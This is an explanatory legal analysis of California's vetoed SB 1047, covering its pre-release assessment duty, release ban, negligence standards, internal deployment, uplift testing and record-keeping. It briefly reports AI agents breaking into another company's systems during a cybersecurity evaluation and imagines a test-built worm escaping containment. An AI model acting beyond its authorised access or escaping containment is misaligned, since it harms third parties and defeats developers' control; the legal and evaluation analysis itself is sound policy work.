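# SB 1047's duty to assess AI models before release and its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk

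## What was SB 1047, and what does negligence law have to do with it?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. It would have required companies that train these models to assess them for catastrophic risks before using or releasing them, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*), and Wiener amended it substantially on 15 August in response to industry advice. The Assembly, the legislature's lower house, passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next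 day by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost without considering where people would use them (Newsom, 2024).

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes a bill alongside its author. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it. Wiener presented the bill as modest, saying after the final vote that it wrote into law commitments the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

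Because of the veto, no court ever interpreted the bill. We can only infer how a judge would have read its vaguer words, mostly from negligence law, where those words have a long history.

### Whom and what the bill covered

Section 22602 of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), contains the definitions. A *covered model* was initially one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The term also included a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (adjusting its numerical parameters with additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, apart from adjustments for inflation.

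A *covered model derivative* was a copy of a covered model, whether unmodified, combined with other software, or modified after training in ways other than fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy also counted if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used too little computing power to make a new covered model. The *developer* was the person or company that initially trained a covered model or fine-tuned an existing one above the threshold. A business that adapted someone else's model cheaply was not a developer and had none of a developer's duties.

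*Critical harm* meant one of four things, if a covered model or derivative caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model conducted the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
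- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also left out harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. The legislature never defined "materially enable". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would not have materially enabled the harm if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch and the developer's model was no help. A court might well have agreed, but this was a supporter's explanation and not part of the bill.

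### The structure of section 22603

Section 22603 contained nearly all of the developer's safety duties. They followed the life of a model from the start of training.

| Subdivision | When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse; be able to shut it down; write, follow and publish (with redactions) a safety and security protocol; take reasonable care to adopt other measures against unreasonable risk |
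| (b) | Before use or release | Assess whether the model is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm; record the tests; take reasonable care over safeguards and over tracing harms back to the model |
| (c) | At use or release | Refrain entirely if there is an unreasonable risk that the model will cause or materially enable a critical harm |
| (d), (e), (f) | Every year | Re-evaluate procedures and safeguards; from 2026, hire an independent auditor; send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer |
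| (g), (h) | After certain events | Report a safety incident within 72 hours; file a first statement of compliance within 30 days of first use or release |

Subdivision (i) required developers to consider industry best practices and official guidance, and subdivision (j) made an exception for conflicting federal contracts.

The discussion below covers the assessment duty in (b)(1), the records and safeguards that (b) attached to it, and the release bar in (c). The assessment duty and the release bar were separate obligations. A developer that released a harmless model without assessing it would have broken (b) but not (c). If the remaining risk was unreasonable, the release bar would have applied even to a developer that had tested its model thoroughly, kept good records and installed every sensible safeguard.

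Neither duty required developers to get the state's permission to release a model. In its June 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill set up no licensing regime. The committee's own version was somewhat like one, though, because from 2028 it would have required developers to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The final text dropped the certificate and kept a yearly audit, so developers would have decided for themselves whether to release a model, though that decision could be challenged later.

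### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is part of tort law, the branch of civil law that deals with compensation for wrongful injury. Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code sets the general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. Under the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Lawyers usually divide the claim into four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

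A person driving home at night owes other road users a duty of reasonable care. Driving in the dark is risky, but Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, uses this example to point out that taking a risk is not by itself negligent. If the driver goes far above the speed limit on a winding residential road, though, a jury could find a breach of that duty, because a reasonably prudent person would have taken more care. Suppose the car hits a cyclist whom it would have missed at a lawful speed. There is causation because the speeding caused the collision, and collisions are a foreseeable result of speeding. The cyclist's broken leg is the damage.

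Carelessness that harms no one is not grounds for a negligence claim. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hurts no one. The police may issue a ticket, but the driver is not liable in negligence.

The same reasoning extends to software. *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of a later bill on AI and civil liability, gives a hypothetical example. A company sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, it skips recommended safety steps and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car running the software comes to an unmarked road closure, accelerates and severely injures a pedestrian. The breach is the failure to test before release, so California law could already hold a company liable for inadequate testing, but only after someone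 was injured.

Negligence law has more difficulty with misuse by third parties, which matters for AI because most of the feared harms involve a criminal or hostile state using the model. People generally have no duty to stop third parties from doing harm. Choi notes exceptions, such as when the defendant actively increased the danger, and adds that courts have sometimes treated malicious hijacking of a system as foreseeable. A developer sued for ordinary negligence could still argue that it had no duty to prevent the misuse and did not cause the harm. SB 1047 would have weakened these arguments, because its definition of critical harm included harm that a model had only "materially enabled".

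Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable no matter how careful they were. If the law held drivers strictly liable, the cyclist could recover damages even from a motorist who drove at ten miles an hour with every light on, because the cyclist would only have to show that the motorist caused the injury. California law treats some claims over defective products this way, although Choi observes that courts have moved most of product liability back towards judgements of reasonableness.

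Some people wanted strict liability for AI as well. LawAI published a commentary on an earlier version of SB 1047 arguing that the bill's rules were reasonable but insufficient. It argued that AI companies should also pay for harm that arises from building systems with unpredictable capabilities, however careful they had been, because otherwise other people bear the cost of the risk. Choi doubts one of the usual arguments for strict liability, which is that it makes the party with the best information use it to prevent accidents. If AI developers do not know how to prevent accidents at a reasonable cost, strict liability only punishes them. The legislature did not adopt strict liability in SB 1047. The Attorney General would have had to show that a developer had violated one of the bill's duties, not just that harm had occurred.

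### Rules before harm and liability after it

A speeding driver faces two kinds of law. The speed limit applies on every journey, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Liability for negligence arises only after an injury, so it influences the driver beforehand only through the prospect of having to pay damages. Lawyers and economists call the first kind *ex ante* (before the event) and the second *ex post* (after it).

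Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability and regulation on four points: how much a public authority knows about a risky activity compared with the people engaged in it, whether those people could pay for all the harm they might do, how likely they are to escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. For critical harms, the first point favours liability and the second favours regulation. AI developers knew far more about their own models than any California agency did, which is a reason to let them choose their own precautions and make them pay for mistakes. But a company that contributed to mass deaths might owe many times what it owned, and the threat of damages beyond what would bankrupt it gives it no further reason to be careful.

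Fathom raises a different problem with relying on lawsuits. Judges and juries who are not experts decide the standard of care years after the events. By then the technology has changed, and companies may learn little from the verdict about what to do next.

SB 1047 was an *ex ante* rule, meaning that its duties applied before any injury, as a speed limit does. But it stated those duties in terms of "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", which come from *ex post* liability, the kind imposed after an injury. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written by the bill's backers, describes both phrases as extremely common legal standards and argues that developers already owed reasonable care under existing tort law.

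The wording took several months to settle. An early version required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly committee thought a developer could read this as an instruction merely to try, so in June 2024 it substituted a flat prohibition. The August amendments then replaced "reasonable assurance", the standard for the safety protocol, with "reasonable care". Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that no one can foresee every harm. The new phrase shifted the standard from the result, a safe model, to the developer's conduct. This change did not apply to the ban on release, which still depended on the risk itself and did not mention care.

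Most of the difficulties with the assessment duty and the release bar come from applying negligence law's standard of reasonable care before any harm has occurred. Reasonable care has no number attached, unlike a speed limit, which a driver can read off a sign and a police officer can check with a radar gun. The California cases that the Judicial Council cites mostly define it only as what a reasonably prudent person would do "under like circumstances". This vagueness is less of a problem in a lawsuit, because the jury can ask what would have prevented a particular accident. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to apply the same standard to catastrophes that had not happened and might never happen, with no chain of causes to trace and hardly any earlier verdicts to go by.

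The bill would also have changed the order in which people applied the standard. In a negligence case, a judge and jury make the decisive judgement at the end. Under the bill, the developer would first have judged its own care and risk, a senior officer would have signed a statement of compliance, and an auditor would have reviewed the developer's compliance every year. A court would have applied the standard last, and only if the Attorney General sued.

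In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked the legislature to move away from enforcement before harm and towards deterrence, so that companies would choose their own precautions and be held responsible for the results. The August amendments partly did this, chiefly by limiting civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) accepted that the amendments had substantially narrowed enforcement before harm, but noted that auditors would still measure compliance with every requirement in the bill, including "reasonable care". Its best understanding was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm. Still, an auditor would probably have been the first outsider to decide whether a developer had been careful enough, and would have done so before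 any harm occurred.

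## Which uses and releases triggered the duties?

The final text from the California Legislature used the same words to define what would trigger the assessment duty and the release ban. Both would have applied when a developer used a covered model or its derivative "for a purpose not exclusively related to" training the model, reasonably evaluating it or complying with state or federal law. They would also have applied when a developer made it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use".

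The duties did not apply to companies that merely used covered models, according to *Regulating the Future* (2024), a guide to the bill by the law firm Gibson Dunn. A bank that built a chatbot on someone else's model, for example, would not have had to assess the model.

The trigger mentioned derivatives because an earlier version of the bill exempted derivative models from most requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection realised that a developer could avoid most of the requirements by training a model and then copying it to different machines.

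### Use inside the company

The wording on use changed during the summer of 2024. In the committee's June version, the assessment duty applied before a developer used a model at all, with no exception for testing. Read literally, this duty was impossible to obey, because a developer has to run a model to assess it. The same version's ban on release was narrower and covered only commercial or public use. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin* (2024), a law firm's note on the July text, observed that the bill did not mention private use, which left its effect on in-house models unclear.

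The August amendments exempted training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, and dropped the words "commercially or publicly" from the ban on use. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi explained the exemption as a way to avoid catch-22s in which a developer could not comply without having already complied.

The most important word in the new trigger was "exclusively". Suppose an AI company finishes training a coding model and gives it to its own engineers. The model writes code for the company's products while researchers record its mistakes. This use is not exclusively related to evaluation, because the company is also using the model to build products. On this reading, the company had to finish its assessment before the engineers started using the model. The release bar also applied to their work, even though no customer had used the model.

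This is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes as a provider making a model available for use inside its own organization. The exemption would probably not have covered AI research that used internally deployed models either. It applied only to the training and evaluation of "the covered model", which most naturally means the model in use. A company that had its newest model write training code for a successor would have been using that model to train a different one.

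A developer could have argued that the legislature was thinking only of releases. Winston & Strawn's *Navigating California's SB 1047* (2024), another law firm's commentary, lists subdivision (b) under pre-deployment obligations, and Calvin also described the required tests as coming before deployment. The bill required developers to keep test records for as long as the model was commercially or publicly available, plus five years, which leaves unclear how long to keep them for a model used only inside the company. The developer could have added that "exclusively" concerns the reason for a trial, not what the trial produces. If engineers try a model on real tasks because those make the most realistic test, keeping the good code afterwards does not change why they ran the trial.

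The by-products argument might well have worked for a short trial with a written plan and an end date, but it is much less convincing for a tool that engineers rely on every day. The broader argument about releases is weaker still, because the legislature limited the yearly compliance statement to models in commercial or public use and had just removed a similar limit from the ban on releases. Winston & Strawn also paraphrase the trigger as use for "purposes beyond training or evaluation", although their heading suggests otherwise. A court would probably have held that internal deployment triggered both duties.

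Other laws are often less clear about whether they cover internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that definitions of "deployment" can leave out internal systems. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats whether European Union law covers them as an open question. Several American state laws, including Colorado's AI Act, define "deploy" as "use", which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests could include a company's use of its own model. In tort law, Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists internal deployment among the limits on the scope of products liability.

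### What counted as reasonable evaluation

The effect of the word "reasonable" before "evaluation" is less clear. A developer might test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks by connecting it to the open internet and leaving the logs unwatched overnight. The purpose would be evaluation, but a careful developer would not test a dangerous model this way. If "reasonable" had the meaning it has in negligence law, the test would have lost the exemption and counted as ordinary use. The developer would then have broken the assessment duty by starting the test before assessing the model, and might also have broken the release ban.

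The opposing reading is that "reasonable" described only the kind of activity, meaning a genuine evaluation of sensible scope. On this reading, a careless test would still have been exempt, because the trigger depended on the purpose of the use. Denying careless testers the exemption would also have revived the catch-22, because a developer would have needed a finished assessment before it could lawfully run the tests for that assessment.

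On this reading, "reasonable" adds little, because "exclusively" already stopped a company from running its business on a model and calling that an evaluation. Elsewhere in section 22603, "reasonable" usually sets a standard for how well the developer must do something. A court could have taken a middle course, letting a developer keep the exemption after ordinary mistakes but not after a test that put outsiders in serious danger. The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation.

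Other duties applied even to exempt testing. Before training began, the developer had to have reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers (section 22603(a)(1)). It had to take reasonable care to adopt other appropriate measures so that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm (section 22603(a)(8)). It also needed a working shutdown capability and had to follow its safety and security protocol as written.

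These duties appear to have continued after training started, even though subdivision (a) opens with the words "Before beginning to initially train a covered model". Nobody can misuse or steal a model that does not exist yet, so the protections make sense only if the developer had to keep them in place. The definition of the protocol supports this reading, since the developer had to make compliance with it a condition of training, operating and possessing the model. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours had no exception for testing, so if a model's weights (its numerical parameters) had escaped during an evaluation, the developer would have had to tell the Attorney General.

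During testing covered by the exemption, a developer had to take reasonable care over the risks. Once the exemption no longer applied, the release ban prohibited any use that carried an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had taken reasonable care.

### Making a model available to others

The bill set no minimum number of users. An early version referred to "commercial, public, or widespread use", but the June amendments removed "widespread", so a single paying customer would have been enough to trigger the duties. Public use did not have to be commercial, so giving a model away would also have triggered them.

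The final text added "foreseeably public" use but did not define the term. It would probably have covered a developer that sent a model's weights to several hundred researchers on condition that they keep the weights private, because a leak is easy to predict with that many recipients.

The exemption for evaluation applied to the developer's own use of the model. It did not apply to making a model available, so a developer could not have avoided the duties by calling a public launch a beta test. The table applies the bill's text to five hypothetical cases.

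| Case | Would it have triggered the duties? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Private red-team test:** contractors spend six weeks attacking a model in an isolated system to find its weaknesses | Probably not | Evaluation is the only purpose, and the contractors cannot use the model for other work |
| **Internal coding agent:** a model writes production code for its developer | Probably yes | The purpose is not exclusively evaluation |
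| **Limited partner preview:** ten companies try a model free for a month and report problems | Probably yes, if they use it in their own businesses | This is commercial use, even though the partners pay nothing |
| **Paid API:** customers' software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers | Yes | The developer is selling access |
| **Weight release:** the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download | Yes | The model is available for public use |

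The partner preview is the hardest of these cases. Partners that only ran agreed tests and discarded the results would have resembled the red-team contractors. But companies join previews partly to find out what they can build, and some would have started using the model in their work immediately.

Internal use would often have triggered the assessment duty before an API or weight release did. A developer that let its engineers use a model for production work before launch would have had to assess it then, perhaps months before any customer saw it.

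### Federal contracts

Where one of the section's duties would "strictly conflict" with a developer's contract with a federal body, Section 22603(j) excused the developer from that duty for work under the contract. Suppose an intelligence agency ordered a special version of a model, and the contract forbade the developer to tell anyone how that version performed in tests. The developer would not have had to describe the results to the Attorney General, because doing so would have broken the contract. It would still have had to assess the model, because it could run tests and keep the results secret. The word "strictly" suggests that extra cost or inconvenience would not have been enough to excuse a developer.

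The exception also covered only what the developer supplied under the federal contract. If the developer sold the same model to the public, every duty applied to those sales, even if a federal agency had used the model first. Zvi thought the clause probably repeated what was already true. Separately, the bill did not apply wherever federal law overrode it. An agency that trained its own model would not have been a developer, because the bill defined a "person" to include only individuals and nongovernmental organisations.

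### The 30-day statement and the yearly re-evaluation

Section 22603(h) required a developer to send the Attorney General its first statement of compliance within 30 days after using or releasing a model, with no notice required beforehand. In the June version, the 30 days began only when the developer made a model available for commercial or public use. The final version used the full trigger, so internal deployment would have started the period too. If engineers had begun using a model for production work on 1 March, the statement would have been due by 31 March, even if the public launch was not until September. It is unclear from the text whether the launch would then have required a second statement.

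After the first statement, developers had to file another each year only while the model, or a derivative they controlled, remained in commercial or public use or available for such use. A model that a company kept to itself might therefore have needed only the first statement, though the Attorney General could have argued that using a model to build the company's products is commercial use.

The yearly re-evaluation in section 22603(d) had no such limit. It applied to any developer of a covered model, although the text did not specify when the year began. The developer had to re-evaluate the procedures, policies, protections, capabilities and safeguards it had put in place under the section. In context, "capabilities" seems to mean things like the ability to shut the model down. The text did not require the developer to repeat the original assessment, but a separate yearly review of the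 safety and security protocol had to account for changes in what the model could do.

### Updated versions of a released model

AI companies often update a model after releasing it. If an update involved enough fine-tuning to pass the bill's thresholds for both computing power and cost, the updated model counted as a new covered model and needed its own assessment.

It is less clear whether a developer had to repeat its assessment after a smaller change, such as giving a model new tools or combining it with other software. These changes produced a derivative, and the developer had to carry out the duties in subdivision (b) before using or releasing it. But the assessment had to cover "the covered model", so a developer could have argued that its original assessment was enough. It could have pointed out that a derivative needed no new 30-day statement if the developer had already filed one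 for the original model. The Attorney General could have answered that this statement was the only requirement in subdivision (b) that the legislature waived for derivatives, and that an old assessment is of little use once new tools have changed what the model can do.

The August amendments appear to contain a drafting mistake about cheap fine-tuning. In the June version, a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with less than the threshold computing power was a derivative. The amendments added the $10 million minimum to protect people who adapt other companies' models, but they put the same minimum in the definition of a derivative. Under a literal reading, a copy that its developer had fine-tuned for $2 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. Zvi assumed that the original developer remained responsible for such copies. A court could have reached that result by treating the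 fine-tuned copy as the same covered model, since otherwise a developer could have escaped the duties with a little extra training.

The release ban would have made this matter less in practice. It applied for as long as the developer used the model or offered it to others, and it expressly covered derivatives. A developer that released a much more capable update without testing it would have had little basis for believing the risk was still reasonable. SB 53, the narrower law on advanced AI that California enacted in 2025, is more explicit about updates. According to the California Legislature's analysis of that law, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

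## What did a developer have to assess and record before release?

Section 22603(b)(1) required a developer to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". That clause is the entire assessment duty in the final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces in full. Paragraph (b)(2) required the developer to record its tests. Neither paragraph specifies which tests to run or what result counts as passing.

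The assessment duty does not mention reasonable care, although the later duties on safeguards and tracing do. A developer that released a model without assessing it could not have defended itself by showing that it had been careful in other ways. How thorough the assessment had to be is less clear. A court is unlikely to have accepted a few hours of informal chat with the model. It would probably have looked to the safety and security protocol, whose testing procedure had to take "reasonable care to evaluate" the risk. On that view, a developer whose careful assessment reached the wrong answer would not have breached the duty.

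A finding of dangerous capability would not by itself have prohibited release. The ban applied only if the risk remained unreasonable with the developer's safeguards in place.

### What "reasonably capable" meant

Earlier drafts set a harder test. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes a version with a "positive safety determination", meaning that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A later draft let developers certify before training that a model would be harmless, which exempted it from most of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to test it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June 2024, so the bill would then have required every developer of a covered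 model to assess the finished model.

"Reasonably" must exclude far-fetched possibilities, since almost any capable model could contribute to a disaster through some chain of events. But "reasonably capable" probably did not mean "likely", because the bill uses "reasonably likely" to cause or materially enable a critical harm in its instructions for updating the computing threshold. Courts usually presume that a legislature means different things by different words. A model could therefore have been reasonably capable of helping to make a biological weapon even if hardly anyone wanted to make one.

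How reliable the model had to be to help someone cause harm would have depended on the task. Suppose a model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts. A novice in a laboratory who cannot tell the right answer from the wrong ones gains little, but an attacker trying to break into a computer system can run all thousand attempts and see which one works.

### Causing and materially enabling

A model causes a critical harm when it does the damage itself, for example by breaking into a power company's network and shutting it down. It materially enables a critical harm when a person does the damage with its help. The June version of the assessment duty mentioned only causing critical harm. The final text added "materially enabling", which made clear that developers had to assess misuse by criminals.

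The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says judges would often have looked at whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. A supporter of the bill took a similar view in *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, after checking the legal terms with a law professor recommended by one of its sponsors. The post suggests that a model that halved the cost of making a bioweapon probably would not count as a but-for cause, because a determined terrorist would pay double. A model that cut the cost a hundredfold probably would, as would one that gave advice no human expert was willing to give.

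These figures are illustrative, and the answer would have depended on the attacker. Halving the cost makes no difference to a hostile state but could be decisive for a small group with little money.

The bill's history only partly supports the but-for reading. An early definition made an explicit comparison, covering only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee removed that wording because it might have excluded cases like a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, since the robot's maker could just as easily have picked up a knife. A developer could have replied that this example concerns harm a model causes itself, and that the legislature later added "materially" to restore a comparison for models that only help someone cause harm. A court would probably have accepted that distinction, and but-for reasoning would then have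 mattered most in cases of misuse and much less where the model carried out the attack.

A strict but-for test also gives an odd result when two companies offer equally helpful models. A criminal who used one could have used the other, so under this test neither developer would have enabled the crime. The legislature seems to have blocked this argument when the help consists of information. The exclusion for public information counts only sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative", so a developer could not have argued that a rival's covered model would have given the same answer.

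### Why the question was about uplift

Because of that exclusion, developers had to measure how much a model added to what people could already do, a quantity researchers call uplift. If a search engine would have given the same dangerous answer, the model's answer was not evidence that the model could materially enable a harm.

Readers of *My takes on SB 1047* disagreed about the exclusion's reference to information that is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". One argued that the ordinary person of tort law knows very little, so a developer might be liable if its model explained facts that any biologist could look up. Another replied that the clause concerns what people can access, regardless of what they already know, and that models too small for the bill to cover already make most specialist knowledge accessible. The second reading fits the words better, and it means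 the standard of comparison would have risen whenever smaller models improved. SB 53 avoids the problem by leaving out the ordinary person. Its exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

It is also unclear how much of a model's help counts as "information". Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dying cell culture and the model works out what went wrong. The underlying biology may be in textbooks, but the diagnosis is not published anywhere. A court could have treated the diagnosis as tutoring rather than information and held that the exclusion did not apply. The exclusion would not have covered a cyberattack that the model carried out itself, because the harm would have come from the model's actions.

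### Testing with and without safeguards

Section 22603(a)(3)(C) also required the protocol to contain a testing procedure to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, taking safeguards into account "as appropriate". The assessment duty instead concerned what the model was capable of and did not mention safeguards.

A model might be able to guide someone through making a pathogen but have filters that block nearly every such request. That model could enable a critical harm, although the risk may be low while the filters work. If the developer tested it only with the filters on, the results would look much like those of a model with no knowledge of biology. The developer would not learn how much the low risk depended on the filters, or what would happen if someone stole the weights and ran the model without them.

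A developer could have objected that some safeguards are part of the model, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the same numerical parameters that hold its knowledge. Read literally, "the covered model" includes its refusals. But the bill lists "removing safeguards" among the ways of modifying a model after training, which suggests that the legislature saw safeguards as separable from the underlying ability. The safer course would have been to test the model with and without its refusals and record both results.

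The assessment duty mentioned only the covered model, while the testing procedure also had to cover its derivatives. The protocol had to describe in detail how the procedure accounted for later modifications and for the possibility that someone might use the model to build another dangerous one. An earlier draft counted an ability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. The final text omitted that rule, so a developer could have argued that the assessment duty did not require it to fine-tune its model to be harmful. The developer would still have needed some way to estimate what fine-tuning by others could do.

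### How an assessment might have worked

The bill left the method to developers, so the steps below are an inference from its definitions and from published research.

1. **Describe the threat.** The developer decides who the attackers are, what resources they have and which part of the task would normally stop them. For biology, they might be people with little laboratory experience who want to produce a dangerous virus. For cyberattack, they might be a small criminal group trying to disable a water system. General lessons in hacking would not have met the bill's definition, which required at least precise instructions.
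2. **Test the abilities the attackers lack.** In biology, testers might begin with written questions about laboratory problems and then watch people try harmless versions of the work. In cybersecurity, they could have the model attack copies of real control systems on an isolated network.
3. **Try hard to draw out the model's full ability.** Testers switch off refusals, provide suitable tools, vary the instructions and allow many attempts. They also need strong containment. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm, only for the worm to escape from the test environment and damage machines around the world.
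4. **Compare the results with what people can do without the model.** A second group attempts the same task using the internet, ordinary software and, on the better reading of the exclusion, smaller AI models. For a cyberattack that the model runs alone, testers could compare its results with those of human attackers who use existing tools.
5. **Reach a judgement and give reasons.** No test can measure mass casualties directly, so the developer has to reason from success at separate steps to the chance of completing the whole attack. It might compare the results with the capability thresholds in its own safety policy, but a company's threshold could not settle what "reasonably capable" meant in law.

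### A trial with 153 novices

The fourth step is expensive, and few researchers have done it in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Leaving out the classifiers suits a question about capability, because it removes one layer of safeguards that could affect the result.

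The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing three of them: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

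Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

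The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virus makers within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study shows even less about later models, which are much better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk. The models of 2025 often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Better models and more practised users could change both. Trained biologists might also gain more than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a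 real attacker would have to obtain.

The trial would have had two further weaknesses as evidence under SB 1047. First, its comparison group had no AI at all, so it measured the help people got from AI in general. The bill's exclusion would have required a narrower comparison between a new covered model and everything else available, including smaller models. Second, the trial was slow. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Few developers would have held back every release for a study that long. A developer could have run a long trial on an older model and used quicker written tests to estimate how much the new one added. But that estimate would have been rough, because Hong and colleagues found that good scores on such tests may overstate how much a model helps novices in a laboratory.

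### What the records had to contain

Under section 22603(b)(2), the developer had to record the "specific tests and test results used in the assessment" in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. A statement that "experts tested the model and found no serious biological risk" would clearly not have met this requirement. For a cyberattack test, the developer would have needed to record at least the model version, the instructions and tools the model received, the target system, the number of attempts, the time allowed for each and the rule for scoring success. For a trial like the one above, the developer would also have needed to record who took part and what the comparison group could use.

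In the June version, this requirement applied to the protocol, which a developer wrote before training. The final text applied it to the records of tests the developer had run. This was more practical, because a developer can rarely specify every test for a model that does not exist yet. It also kept the details out of a document the developer had to publish, where they might have helped someone build a weapon.

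The reference to third parties determined how detailed the records had to be, but gave outsiders no right to see them. The Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted protocol and audit report, but the bill has no similar provision for test records. The yearly auditor would have had access to whatever unredacted materials the audit required. An outside researcher would have needed the developer's permission and usually access to the model.

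The duty to record tests had two possible gaps. The developer had to make the records only "as and when reasonably possible", which would have excused a short delay during busy testing but probably not records reconstructed after an accident. The duty also covered only the tests "used in the assessment", so a developer that ran ten tests and left two results it disliked out of its conclusion could have argued that it had not used those two tests. A court would probably have rejected this argument, since the developer had to look at the results to discard them.

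### Can anyone know everything a model can do?

Testers can show that a model has an ability by watching it succeed, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a better instruction or an extra tool might have changed the outcome. The bill's critical harms also included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, and developers can't test for a danger nobody has thought of. On this view, the assessment duty required knowledge that no developer could have.

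Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* attributes part of the dispute over SB 1047 to mistaken accounts of its text. The final text required developers to assess a model before release but did not require them to prove that it was safe. An honest assessment could have listed the abilities tested, the results and the questions still open. In their yearly statement of compliance, developers also had to assess the risk that following their protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm, so the legislature expected some doubt to remain.

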